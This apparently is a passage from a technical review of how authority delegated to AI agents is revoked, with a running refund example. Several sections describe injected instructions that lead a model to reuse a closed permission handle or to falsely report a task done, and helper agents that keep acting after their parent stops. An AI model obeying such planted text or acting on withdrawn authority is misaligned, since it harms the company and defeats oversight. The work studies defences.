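The counter is less precise than a list. If Dana kept the right to approve refunds under $50, the company would have to issue new tokens for those refunds, because the old ones would fail along with her other tokens. The payment service also needs the current number. If its saved copy still reads 7, it accepts the old tokens. If it restores an old backup, tokens it had already refused could start working again.

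Subramanian and Sengupta mention a more elaborate variant, a cryptographic accumulator, which is a short published value that represents the whole set of valid tokens. Each token carries a proof of membership and the epoch of the value that the proof relates to. When the issuer removes a token from the set, the token's proof no longer works against the new value. The service downloads one small value instead of a list, but the cryptography is complex to manage.

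### Tokens narrowed offline

In the earlier macaroon example, the payment service issued a permission m for Dana's refunds, and the assistant narrowed it to order 4127 before passing it to the payments agent.

Cancelling everything that came from m is fairly easy. Each narrowed copy still begins with m, so the payment service can refuse any macaroon that does, however many conditions the agents have added. Each copy also keeps any epoch written into m, so the service can refuse them all by rejecting that epoch.

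It is much harder to cancel the payments agent's copy and leave the assistant's in place. The issuer took no part in making that copy, so it has no record of it and no identifier to put on a revocation list. The assistant could have added a condition such as "only while ticket 83 is open", but the payment service would then have to look up the ticket, and the check would no longer be offline. Biscuit gives each added block its own revocation identifier, so the payments agent's copy can be listed separately. Someone still has to record that identifier when an agent creates the block, and later deliver it to every service that might receive the token.

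A service can also check the whole chain. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao describe AgentCap, in which a gateway works back from the last agent's token to the original, checking at every step that the signature is valid, that the permission has not widened and that nobody has revoked it. It never relies on earlier results. The company can therefore cut off the payments agent alone, or the assistant and everything after it. This works because every call passes through a gateway with access to the revocation records. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that the delay grows with the chain's length if the service has to check each token with a different issuer.

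*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) tries to make revocation work entirely offline, for places such as disaster zones where networks fail. A revocation is a signed statement that refers to an earlier one, and a service ignores any permission for which it has a matching revocation. The service can check this offline, but only against the statements it has. The holder of a cancelled permission has no reason to supply the revocation, so getting it to the service still depends on the network.

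The OpenID Foundation's whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation as "largely unsolved" in systems where agents delegate to one another, especially with offline tokens, because there is no clear and immediate way to pass a revocation down a chain of them. That is too pessimistic for a single company whose agents all go through one gate. There, a forwarder or a check of the whole chain can handle revocation, provided the gate is running and nothing bypasses it.

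The description is fair for chains that cross several companies, where no one has a full list of the copies and the services may not share a way to receive notices. According to the whitepaper, the Shared Signals Framework should help, as should a newer protocol that lets a login provider send a service a direct command such as "Unauthorize". Both depend on every service in the chain adopting them. Part of the problem has no solution because, as Liu and colleagues note, no protocol can deliver news of a change to a gateway it can't reach. The whitepaper therefore also recommends capping the number of operations a credential allows, to limit the harm when a revocation arrives late.

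### A gate that withdraws permissions when a subtask ends

In the cases so far, someone has had to decide to end Dana's permission. But an agent needs many of its permissions for only part of a task, so those could end without anyone deciding. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a gate that automatically withdraws such permissions from coding agents.

PORTICO works from a task contract written before the agent starts. The contract lists what the agent may use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end each later permission, and what it may never have. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to api.py and carry it through to serialization.py.

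1. The task starts. The model can use api.py, the test file for it and the command that runs those tests.
2. The model tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids them.
3. The model requests access to serialization.py. The contract allows this on request, so PORTICO records a grant and creates handles for the file, with labels such as "g0001:r1". The request doesn't open the file. It only adds the handles to what the model can use at its next step.
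4. The model reads and edits the file through the handles. Each time, PORTICO checks its own records to confirm that the handle belongs to this task, the current epoch, this file and this kind of operation.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the model's options.
6. The model presents an old handle again. PORTICO refuses before anything happens to the file.

The name and contents of serialization.py remain in the conversation after step 5, but the model can't use them to reach the file. It needs a new grant with new handles. A request from the model isn't enough to reopen a closed grant, because PORTICO also requires a new event from a source it trusts, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of work.

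Closing a grant also requires a trusted event, such as a result from a test that PORTICO started itself or a revocation by a logged-in person. If the model writes that it has finished the subtask, PORTICO only logs the statement. If PORTICO acted on such statements, planted text could keep a grant open or close it early by persuading the model to make a false report.

To test the effect of closing grants, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that had the same starting permissions and issued the same grants at the same moments, but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. After the subtask ended, the agent tried to read the temporary file again. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other system allowed all ten.

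A system that never withdraws permissions will accept old ones, so the design made the ten-to-ten split almost certain. The result confirms that PORTICO's code works and that, in these runs, withdrawing the permission didn't stop the agent from finishing. It can't show how often agents reuse old permissions in ordinary work, or how much harm that causes. The scenarios were small and artificial, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs as a check on reproducibility, not as independent samples. Rereading a file is fairly harmless, and neither system recorded a forbidden effect in this test.

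Two smaller tests involved more serious actions. In six scripted cases, the system without revocation carried out every forbidden write through an old handle, and PORTICO carried out none. In six more cases, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B used a handle legitimately and then received a planted instruction to use it again after the grant had closed. The actions included changing files, altering version-control data and sending data over the network. The system without revocation again carried out the forbidden action in all six cases, and PORTICO in none.

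PORTICO's protection covers only calls that pass through it. The test system handled requests one at a time. A host that runs several at once would have to check the handle again just before each effect.

In other tests, withdrawing permissions kept the agent from finishing some tasks. Across 42 combinations of task and model, it finished 31 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some contracts closed a permission too early or had no trusted way to reopen it, and some models did not request a new grant. In a larger set of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools and files. A version of PORTICO that could not issue later grants completed only about a fifth, so the agent needs to be able to request more permissions. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long it takes to write a good contract.

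The protection seems to come mainly from refusing the old handle, and less from hiding options that the model can't use. Santos-Grueiro tried a version that applied the same checks but kept showing the model a broad set of options. It prevented forbidden effects equally well, though it had to block more attempts in one set of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

For refunds, a contract could open a permission when Dana submits the damaged-goods list and close it when the payment service processes the last order. The company's personnel system could be another trusted source, so Dana's move would close the permission at once.

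### Revoking everything at once

An issuer sometimes can't tell which tokens have been stolen. This happened in August 2025 with Drift, a Salesloft product that powers an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. Customers had connected Drift to other services, including Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. Someone stole the OAuth tokens that Drift held for these connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google, reported that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce received valid tokens, so the theft did not rely on any flaw in Salesforce. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* put the number of affected customers at up to 700.

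On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This cut off the thief, but it also disconnected customers whose data the thief had never touched. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect so that their old tokens would stop working. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the notice did not mention the token theft, so customers had little reason to check whether their data had been stolen.

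This broad revocation still missed the tokens the thief had taken for Drift Email, a separate connection. The thief had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google announced on 28 August that it had revoked those tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace. It advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

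The thief had also searched the exported records for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable any of these. Each company had to find the secrets in its own records and replace each one.

Salesloft could have left some customers' tokens active only if it had known which ones were safe. Revoking only some tokens requires a record of where each token is and who has used it, and companies have to keep that record before a theft. A company that connects an assistant to a dozen services could at least list the tokens it holds for each and rehearse replacing them. Otherwise, the staff deciding on a mass revocation won't know what will stop working, and they may delay while the thief still has access.

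### Who may revoke when Dana changes jobs

Dana's move calls for something narrower. She remains an employee and keeps most of her access, but she should lose one right that afternoon.

Under the revocation standard from Lodderstedt and colleagues, the client that received the token sends the revocation request. Here the client is the assistant's host, which may have no information about the move. The standard also allows the person who gave access to withdraw it, and the authorisation server to cancel tokens for security reasons. Dana could therefore end her assistant's access, but the company can't depend on her to remember. Her manager has no direct role in the protocol, so the manager's decision has to reach the authorisation server by another route.

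Many companies use SCIM, a standard for updating accounts to match personnel records as people join, change roles or leave. When the personnel system records Dana's move, SCIM can remove her from the group that may approve refunds. Any token issued to her after that will lack the right to approve refunds, but the tokens she already has remain valid.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a company's login system or a security tool ask an authorisation server to cancel all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. This would cancel more of Dana's tokens than necessary, but she would only have to log in once to receive tokens that match her new role. If the company cancels her tokens before it updates her group, she could log in again and receive a new token for refunds.

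Agents with their own identities need separate attention. In Salapa's gateway, a scheduled job keeps its own permissions when its owner loses hers. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, reports an industry group's view that every identity issued to software should appear in an authoritative registry with an "owner of record". If Dana owns the overnight refund job, her move should trigger an alert to someone who can transfer the job or stop it.

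*Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends automating such transfers and not tying an agent too closely to one user's work. The new owner should have to give the job a new grant, because otherwise Dana's authority over refunds would outlast her time in finance. If nobody takes over the job, the company should delete the job's identity and remove it from every service's access list, because an identity without current tokens may still be able to get new ones.

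Software can revoke permissions as well. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each suspicious event, including each refused call. After two such events in a row, the score is about 0.39 and the agent loses permission to change anything. After a third, the score is about 0.27 and the agent loses every permission. This is faster than waiting for a person, but an outsider could plant instructions that provoke three refused calls and shut down an assistant that had done no damage.

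More people can safely be allowed to revoke permissions than to grant them, for the same reason that a company might let Sam pause refunds but not start them. The finance manager, the owner of the payment service and the security team could each be allowed to end Dana's refund rights without asking the others. Only someone who could have granted those rights should be able to restore them. The assistant's model should not be able to restore them, regardless of what it reads about Dana's new job.

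## How much can an agent do before a withdrawal takes effect?

After Dana loses her refund rights at two o'clock, the assistant's token still contains a copy of her permission from that morning, and the payment service may have saved an "allow" answer when it last checked her record, before the change.

The staleness window is how long, or for how many calls, a service keeps accepting a permission after it has been withdrawn. A one-minute window hardly matters when a person has to click a button for each refund, but software can make thousands of calls in that time.

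### Counting the calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares tokens to the cached copies of memory values that each processor keeps in a multiprocessor computer. When one processor changes a value, the hardware has to stop the others from using their old copies. Revoking a permission is like changing the value. Parakhin uses this comparison to derive four limits on how many calls an agent can make after the issuer revokes its permission. In each, v is the number of calls the agent makes per second.

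- **Expiry.** In the worst case, the issuer revokes the permission just after issuing a token, so the token has its whole lifetime T left. The agent can make v × T calls.
- **Pushed notice.** The notice takes d seconds to reach the service, which allows v × d calls.
- **Periodic check.** The service asks the issuer again every c seconds. If it asked just before the revocation, it waits c seconds to ask again and up to d more for the news to arrive, which allows v × (d + c) calls.
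- **Limited uses.** The credential covers n calls, after which the agent needs a new one. If the agent has made k calls when the issuer revokes the permission, it can make n − k more, so at most n. The issuer then refuses to renew.

Only the last limit does not depend on the agent's speed, which makes a large difference for fast agents and can be a disadvantage for slow ones.

| Agent's speed | 60-second token | Five-minute token | 50-use credential |
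|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calls a second | 6,000 | 30,000 | 50 |
| 1 call a second | 60 | 300 | 50 |
| 1 call a minute | 1 | 5 | 50 |

A 50-use credential is stricter than a 60-second token only if the agent makes more than 50 calls a minute. With 50 uses left, an assistant that issues 20 refunds a day could continue for two and a half days after a withdrawal. Parakhin recommends against time-limited credentials for agents that make more than about ten calls a second. A company can also set both limits, so the credential expires at whichever it reaches first.

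Parakhin tested the formulas in a simulation that measures time in "ticks", which can stand for any length of time. In the simulation, a sales agent makes 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes the agent's permission at the start.

| Method | Setting | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Pushed notice | 5 ticks' delay | 500 |
| Periodic check | Every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
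| Limited uses | 50 uses | 50 |

These results largely follow from the assumptions. The simulated agent made exactly 100 calls in every tick, so all ten runs gave the same totals, and each total is the product of numbers Parakhin chose. The simulation checks the arithmetic and the code, but it doesn't measure how fast real agents work or how long real notices take.

One simulated result is also below the formula's limit, although the paper reports an exact match. The scenario lists a network delay of five ticks, so the formula for periodic checks should give a limit of 100 × (5 + 23), or 2,800. Parakhin gets 2,400 by using a delay of one tick.

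In a second scenario, ten payment agents acted at random and much more slowly. The average number of calls that got through was 14.9 with pushed notices, 29.9 with expiry, 32.3 with limited uses and 35.3 with periodic checks. In a third scenario, 16 calls got through with limited uses and about 2,951 with expiry, 184 times as many. But the tokens in that scenario lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so no token expired. A shorter token lifetime would have given a much smaller ratio.

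### What a limit on uses leaves open

A credential limited to 50 uses still leaves up to $50,000 at risk if each refund can be as large as $1,000, and an agent that can delete a database needs only one call to do so. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls within the limit. For refunds, capping the total amount would be more useful than capping the number of calls.

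In one of their tests of planted instructions, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao included a gate that enforced only time and use limits. It allowed eight calls before the uses ran out. Their full gate, which also checks the order of the agent's steps and where argument values came from, blocked all three malicious calls and let the intended task finish.

The limit also applies to each credential separately. In the AgentCap system, an agent that delegates may not give the recipient more uses than it has itself. If the assistant has 50 uses and delegates to ten agents, each could receive 50 without breaking this rule, and together they could make 500 calls. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which two purchasing agents that may each buy one item can together exceed a permission meant for a single purchase. A shared limit needs a shared record of the uses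 that agents have reserved or consumed. Two gateways that accept copies of one token also need a shared record instead of separate counts. Checking a shared record on every call brings back the network lookup that the use limit was supposed to avoid.

Renewal also takes time. Parakhin puts the overhead of an n-use credential at one renewal per n calls, or 2% when n is 50. But an agent making 100 calls a second uses up a 50-use credential in half a second. If each renewal takes a tenth of a second, the agent spends a sixth of its time waiting. It could fetch the next credential early, but it might then have more than 50 uses left when the company revokes its permission.

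Setting n to 1 removes most of the exposure, because only a call the issuer has already approved can still go through after a withdrawal. It also requires a check with the issuer before every call, which adds the same delay and dependence on the issuer as any other online check.

The delay from checking for revocation at each use may be acceptable. *A Proof-Carrying File System with Revocable and Use-Once Certificates* (Morgenstern, Garg and Pfenning) describes a file system that checks a database of used and revoked certificates when a program opens a file, and reports that the database added no significant overhead in practice. A payment service that has to contact an issuer at another company could wait longer. It also has to decide whether a failed call counts as a use. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems* (Bowers, Bauer and colleagues) describes protections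 against losing a use to a failure or to someone's misbehaviour. Without them, a timeout could use up a single-use credential even though the refund it authorized never took place.

### Leases

Parakhin calls an expiring token a "lease", but the original idea has a further rule that changes what revocation means. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, wanted workstations to keep copies of files without using outdated ones. Their lease gives its holder specified rights over some data for a limited time. In their example, it works like this:

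1. A workstation opens a program stored on a file server and receives a copy with a ten-second lease.
2. Five seconds later, it opens the program again and uses its copy without contacting the server.
3. Someone installs a new version. The server holds back the change until every workstation with a lease has agreed to discard its copy, or until the leases have run out.
4. Once the lease has expired, the workstation has to check with the server before it uses the program again.

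The server grants no new leases on a file while a change to it is waiting, so repeated lease requests can't block the change forever. Gray and Cheriton apply the same rule to cached information about who may open a file.

The payment service could hold a ten-second lease on the list of people who may approve refunds. When the company removes Dana, the change takes effect once the service drops its copy or the lease ends. Until then, the assistant can issue refunds in her name, but her permission is officially still in force, and the company knows exactly when it will end. With an ordinary token, the issuer may report that it has cancelled the permission while services still accept the token.

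A lease of zero seconds means checking every time. A lease without an end depends entirely on notices. The Andrew file system used this approach, and workstations that had lost contact could work with old data for up to ten minutes, until their next check. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, for unshared files, a ten-second lease would cut the traffic for checking copies to a tenth of what a zero-second lease would need. They based this on one workstation rebuilding a program, which opens the same files repeatedly, so an agent that rarely repeats a permission check would save less.

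Leases also depend on clocks. If the payment service's clock runs slow, the service may keep using the list after the company believes the lease has ended. A fast clock only makes the service renew too early.

### Heartbeats

A service can require frequent proof that the party behind a token is still active, rather than wait for a long-lived token to expire. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes this for agents that create other agents. Without this check, if an operator shut down a coding agent that had started 50 helpers, the helpers could keep running on tokens that remain valid for an hour.

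In Deochake's design, every ten seconds the parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, and sends it to its helpers. The heartbeat contains an epoch number that advances with each interval. When a helper calls a service, it sends its own credential and the latest heartbeat. It also signs the heartbeat's epoch number and signature, together with a random value from the service. The service checks the signatures against a stored public key and uses its own clock to work out the heartbeat's age, without contacting the parent or an issuer. Once the operator stops the parent, no new heartbeats arrive, and every helper below it loses access.

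The staleness window W has the bound

W ≤ A + h + e,

where A is the greatest heartbeat age that the service accepts, h is the interval between heartbeats and e is the largest difference between the clocks. Deochake suggests 30 seconds for A and 10 for h. The service then accepts a heartbeat during its own ten-second interval and the next three. If the parent stops just after sending one, its helpers have 40 seconds left. A service whose clock is a second slow may add another second.

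At 100 calls a second, an agent can still make 4,000 calls in 40 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over an OAuth token that lasts an hour, but a 60-second token has a window only one and a half times as long as the heartbeat's.

Deochake also tested the design with five agents running GPT-4o-mini, with settings that gave a 20-second limit. After the parent stopped, the agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded, and the tokens would have worked for most of another hour. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the heartbeat helped only by shortening the window. The paper's claim of no calls after revocation applies only to calls made after the window has closed.

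Losing an occasional heartbeat does little harm. In a simulation that dropped 10% of heartbeats, the service refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. But if heartbeats stop, every helper loses access within about 40 seconds, even though nobody has revoked anything. The operator can allow a grace period, but each extra interval adds ten seconds to the window. A service clock that is 30 seconds behind extends the window to 70 seconds. Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can produce fresh heartbeats until someone notifies every service.

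A heartbeat shows that the parent agent is running, not whether Dana still has her refund rights. The assistant keeps running for the rest of the team after she moves, so its heartbeats continue. The company would need a separate heartbeat for her refund rights. In Deochake's design, a parent can cut off a single helper by no longer sending it heartbeats. But all of a parent's helpers receive the same heartbeat, so a helper that has been cut off could use one that another helper passes on.

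The bound also starts only when the operator stops the parent, and Deochake leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. If Dana's manager records her move 20 minutes late, that adds 20 minutes to any of the windows above. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) adds that expiry and heartbeats work only if every use is checked and the limit also covers credentials derived from the original. A token may already have been used to create another token, or to start a stored job that never presents the original again.

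### Old permissions and new content

Even a short delay before a withdrawal takes effect can be too long if something important changes during it. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's system for storing permissions for services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube, calls this the "new enemy" problem. For example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before his removal, Bob can read the new material.

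A user who has lost access to a folder can also read documents added later if the system applies two permission changes in the wrong order. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder and then has Charlie move documents into it. The documents take their permissions from the folder, so Bob can read them if the system applies the move before his removal.

Dana's move could cause the same problem. Suppose the company removes her from a finance folder at 2:00, and at 2:01 a colleague adds a list of customers suspected of refund fraud. If Dana asks the assistant about the folder at 2:02 and the gate uses a permission list from 1:58, she gets a file she was never entitled to read, unlike the older files, which she could have read that morning.

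Checking the newest permissions every time would prevent this. Google keeps copies of its permission data in more than 30 places around the world, though, and Pang and colleagues explain that synchronising them for every check would cause long delays and make the system less available. They attach a marker to each version of the content instead:

1. When the colleague saves the fraud list, Zanzibar checks the colleague's right to do so against the latest permissions. It returns a marker, called a "zookie", that encodes the time, here 2:01.
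2. The application stores the marker with the file.
3. When Dana asks to read the file, the application sends the marker with the permission check.
4. Zanzibar must use permissions from 2:01 or later. These include her removal at 2:00, so it refuses.

Files that haven't changed for a while have older markers, so Zanzibar can usually check them against a nearby copy. In a week of measurements from December 2018, checks with markers more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer markers. Half of the checks with older markers took about three milliseconds or less.

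A marker on the order would not be enough for a refund. Order 4127 may not have changed since the morning, so its marker would allow a check against the morning's permissions, and Dana's refund would pass. A refund is more like saving a file than reading one, because each refund has a new effect. Zanzibar checks changes to content against the latest permissions, and a gate could do the same for refunds while using a recent copy for order lookups.

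### When the issuer cannot be reached

If the payment service loses contact with the issuer, it must either refuse refunds that may be legitimate or accept permissions that the company may have withdrawn. If the outage lasts 20 minutes and the assistant normally requests six refunds an hour, refusing them delays about two refunds. Allowing them usually does no harm, but someone who has taken over an agent that can make 100 calls a second could make 120,000 calls in those 20 minutes.

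An attacker may also cause the outage by blocking the service's connection to the issuer. This keeps a revoked token working if the service allows calls during an outage, or stops everyone's refunds if it refuses them.

Google's services have to deny access when they get no response from Zanzibar, which is one reason Pang and colleagues worked so hard to keep it running. They report that it was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Most companies can't expect that of their own permission system, so they will more often have to decide whether to refuse a call when the system doesn't respond. Deochake considers refusal the right default where an out-of-control agent could do irreversible harm.

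Refusing can cause harm too. If an agent's job is to freeze suspicious payments, a gate that blocks the agent during an outage lets the fraud continue. Whether the gate refuses during an outage should therefore depend on the action. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer infrastructure, refuses high-consequence actions when it can't get fresh revocation data. A system that keeps a copy of this data must limit the copy's age and record which epoch it used for each decision. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking authority in transactions, also sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence, based partly on the transaction's risk.

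A use limit can help even when the issuer is unreachable because, as Parakhin points out, the agent can still make only the calls it has left. The payment service could also keep its own small allowance for outages, such as five refunds of up to $50 each across all agents. The company could then lose at most $250 during an outage to refunds made under withdrawn permissions, and a $400 refund would have to wait until the service could reach the issuer.

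## When has withdrawn authority stopped having effects?

At 1:58, Dana asks for a $400 refund on order 4127. The assistant passes the work to the payments agent, which has the payment service set aside $400 and puts a message in the service's queue. At 2:00, Dana moves to marketing and the company ends her refund rights. It cancels the task, revokes the token and shuts down the assistant's process, and all three steps succeed. At 2:05, a worker program at the payment service takes the message from the queue and sends the $400.

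The worker paid because the payment service had accepted the message earlier and the worker did not check the token again. This would have happened even if the service had started refusing Dana's token right at two o'clock, so a staleness window did not cause the payment.

Whether the company should mind depends on why it withdrew the permission. If Dana only changed jobs, it may be willing to pay a refund that she was entitled to request at 1:58. If someone had stolen her account, it would want to stop the payment. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) includes this choice in its definition of when a grant has ended. A grant has ended only when nobody can obtain new permissions under it and no permission already issued can still lead to an effect that the company's rules reject, though other work may continue.

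### What each kind of stop establishes

Revoking a permission is separate from cancelling the task that uses it, so a task can keep running after its token is revoked, and a token can remain valid after its task is cancelled.

| Step that succeeded | What the company knows | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task | The agent or service received the request to stop | Work in progress finishes anyway |
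| Revoking the token | The issuer no longer treats this token as valid | Work that a service has already accepted goes ahead |
| Ending the process | One program has stopped | Other programs continue with what it gave them |

Both Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents, treat cancellation as a request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes this as unavoidable, because a remote service may already be past the point where it can stop.

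Agent frameworks have a similar gap inside a single program. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The tests used ordinary functions in place of a model and recorded when each effect happened. In every framework, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, because cancelling the run released the code waiting for the tool but did not stop the thread.

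The frameworks' handling of timeouts varied more. In three frameworks, an action finished after the caller had received a timeout error. CrewAI reported the timeout only once the action was complete, and the OpenAI kit did not allow its timeout on a kind of tool it could not interrupt. All five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action let a second, parallel action go ahead during the pause.

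These tests show that the frameworks allow such failures, but they don't measure how often the failures happen in use. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including one of a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after someone cancelled it. Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that refuses any later action from a cancelled run. It blocked every failure in the tests, but it works only if every action passes through it.

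Rechecking an agent's permission before each action can stop an agent that ignores cancellation. *Nexus* (2026) describes a platform that can do this. In six paired tests, agents that kept their permission finished the task. When the researchers revoked the permission after an agent's first read, the platform blocked the write that followed. The check stops the agent's next action, but not one that another service has already accepted.

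### What can carry authority onward

A carrier of the original agent's authority is anything that can cause an effect after that agent has stopped. Dana's refund could have at least six carriers.

| Carrier | How the refund could still happen | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credential | The payments agent traded Dana's token for another one before two o'clock | Revoking the second token too |
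| Queue entry | A worker takes the message later | A check on Dana's authority just before payment |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts the refund overnight | Disabling the timer and any run it has already started |
| Webhook (an address that another service contacts when something happens) | The warehouse reports the return, which triggers the refund | Refusing triggers set up under the old authority |
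| Reservation | The service has set aside $400 and needs only a signal to send it | A check before the service releases the money |
| Accepted operation | The service has committed to the refund and is processing it | Nothing that depends on a further permission check |

Sub-agents that outlive their parent, like the helpers in Deochake's example, can also prolong the effects of withdrawn authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats them as a sign of gaps in how a company manages its agents' identities and lifecycles. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a shutdown controller that keeps records of delegated tasks, schedules and launched programs where the agents cannot change them. If those records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

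Cancelling queued calls may achieve little, because most of the harm can come from calls that agents have not yet made. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied how a faulty output spreads from one agent to others. Across seven test workflows, 76 harmful actions were still preventable when a late alert arrived, and agents had issued only one of them.

In Zhan and colleagues' smart-home test, an assistant had already read a corrupted device schedule. After the researchers blocked the schedule at its source, 13 more commands based on it reached a desk lamp. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. Airlock traced what had used the schedule and revoked only the assistant's right to control the lamp. No more faulty commands got through, and the assistant kept answering users, though many of its answers still relied on the bad schedule. The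 test traced bad data rather than withdrawn permissions, but a company handling Dana's refund has the same choice between stopping too little, stopping everything, and keeping records detailed enough to avoid both.

Santos-Grueiro found that widely used infrastructure can continue work it has already accepted. In NATS, a messaging system, an administrator can delete all stored messages. After this deletion, NATS reported no messages stored or pending, but a message it had already handed to an application still took effect in all 30 trials. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, Santos-Grueiro paused a request after the permission check and deleted the permission. Kubernetes then refused a new request but completed the paused one in all 30 trials.

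Santos-Grueiro deliberately held the work back in each trial, so the 30 out of 30 does not indicate how often this happens in practice. It does show that a count of zero, or a refusal of new requests, is weak evidence that old work has finished. Waiting for the application to finish before reporting the deletion complete prevented the effects in the NATS tests, and checking the permission again later in the request prevented them in the Kubernetes tests.

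### Retiring one source of authority

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol for deciding when one source of authority, which it calls a root, can no longer cause anything new. The result is "root-scoped quiescence". Quiescence ordinarily means that all activity has stopped, but here only the activity that depends on one root has to end. The root in this case is Dana's grant, currently at epoch 7, and the protocol would retire it as follows:

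1. **Retire the epoch.** The company's authority ledger advances the counter to 8. In the same transaction, it fixes a list of every agent, service and message channel that work under epoch 7 could reach, and a list of every message already sent under that epoch.
2. **Stop new permissions.** From then on, the issuer refuses to create, pass on or widen any permission under epoch 7. Existing tokens, jobs and messages are unaffected so far.
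3. **Find the dependent work.** Each task has a record of whose authority it is using. The protocol selects those that rely on Dana's.
4. **Install a barrier at each sink.** A sink is the service that makes an effect durable, here the payment service. It records the barrier in its own log and refuses every epoch 7 refund that comes later in that log. For each relevant refund that it accepted earlier, it issues a signed receipt.
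5. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the list must have exactly one recorded outcome. Either a known task accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
6. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report on its own part, and a verifier checks that the reports cover the whole list and refer to the same retirement.

If the payment service installs its barrier at 2:04, the worker's attempt at 2:05 fails. If it installs the barrier at 2:06, the refund goes through, and the service must issue a receipt for it. The protocol therefore guarantees that each sink has a definite last moment for old refunds and that the company has a record of those that went through before then, but some may still go through after two o'clock. Each service orders events by its own log, so the company does not have to synchronise its clock with the payment service's.

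The verifier returns one of three answers. "Quiescent" means every part of the list has the required evidence. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still active, such as a refund message with no recorded outcome. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If one report shows live work and another is missing, the answer is "not quiescent", because the missing report could not change that. Waiting or retrying never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent" without new evidence.

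### Two empty queues and a message between them

Step 5 is needed even after the payments agent and the payment service have both reported that they have no work left, because a message can still be in transit between them. Suppose the payments agent sent the refund message at 1:59, before the company retired the epoch, and the network delayed it. At 2:03, the agent correctly reports that its outgoing queue is empty. A moment later, just before the message arrives, the payment service correctly reports that its incoming queue is empty.

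The protocol gives each message its own identifier and matches sent and received messages individually. Comparing totals is unreliable because the agent can send ten messages and the service receive ten even though one was lost and another arrived twice. Asking both sides again may only repeat the problem with another delayed message. A message the service accepts counts as settled only when it belongs to a named task, which must then also finish or close.

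In the 1980s, computer scientists worked on the similar problem of detecting when a computation spread over several machines had ended. Their methods also track messages between machines, but they test whether all the processes are idle. That would be the wrong test for Dana's grant, because the payments agent may be busy with other people's refunds after her authority has ended, and every process may be idle while a timer waits to start one of her refunds.

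### Work that two managers support

Suppose Omar, the operations manager, also has the right to approve refunds, and he and Dana have each authorised the payments agent to process the damaged-goods list. When Dana loses her rights, shutting down everything she authorised would stop work that Omar still wants. Leaving the agent running would let refunds started on Dana's authority continue without anyone deciding that they should.

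Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address the first danger. They draw authority as a graph G, with an arrow for each delegation. If the company withdraws the arrow e, the agents that should lose authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

which means those that could trace their authority to a valid source before the change and cannot do so afterwards. The payments agent can still trace its authority to Omar, so it keeps working.

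The researchers compared this rule with a cascade that cuts off everything below the withdrawn delegation. In all 320 test withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source, their rule preserved the agent and the cascade cut it off. This result follows from the definitions, so the test mainly confirms that the code applies them correctly. Shared agents do seem to be common. Of 47 workflows the researchers extracted from open-source applications, 31 had at least one step with more than one incoming arrow, although an arrow does not always represent a grant of authority.

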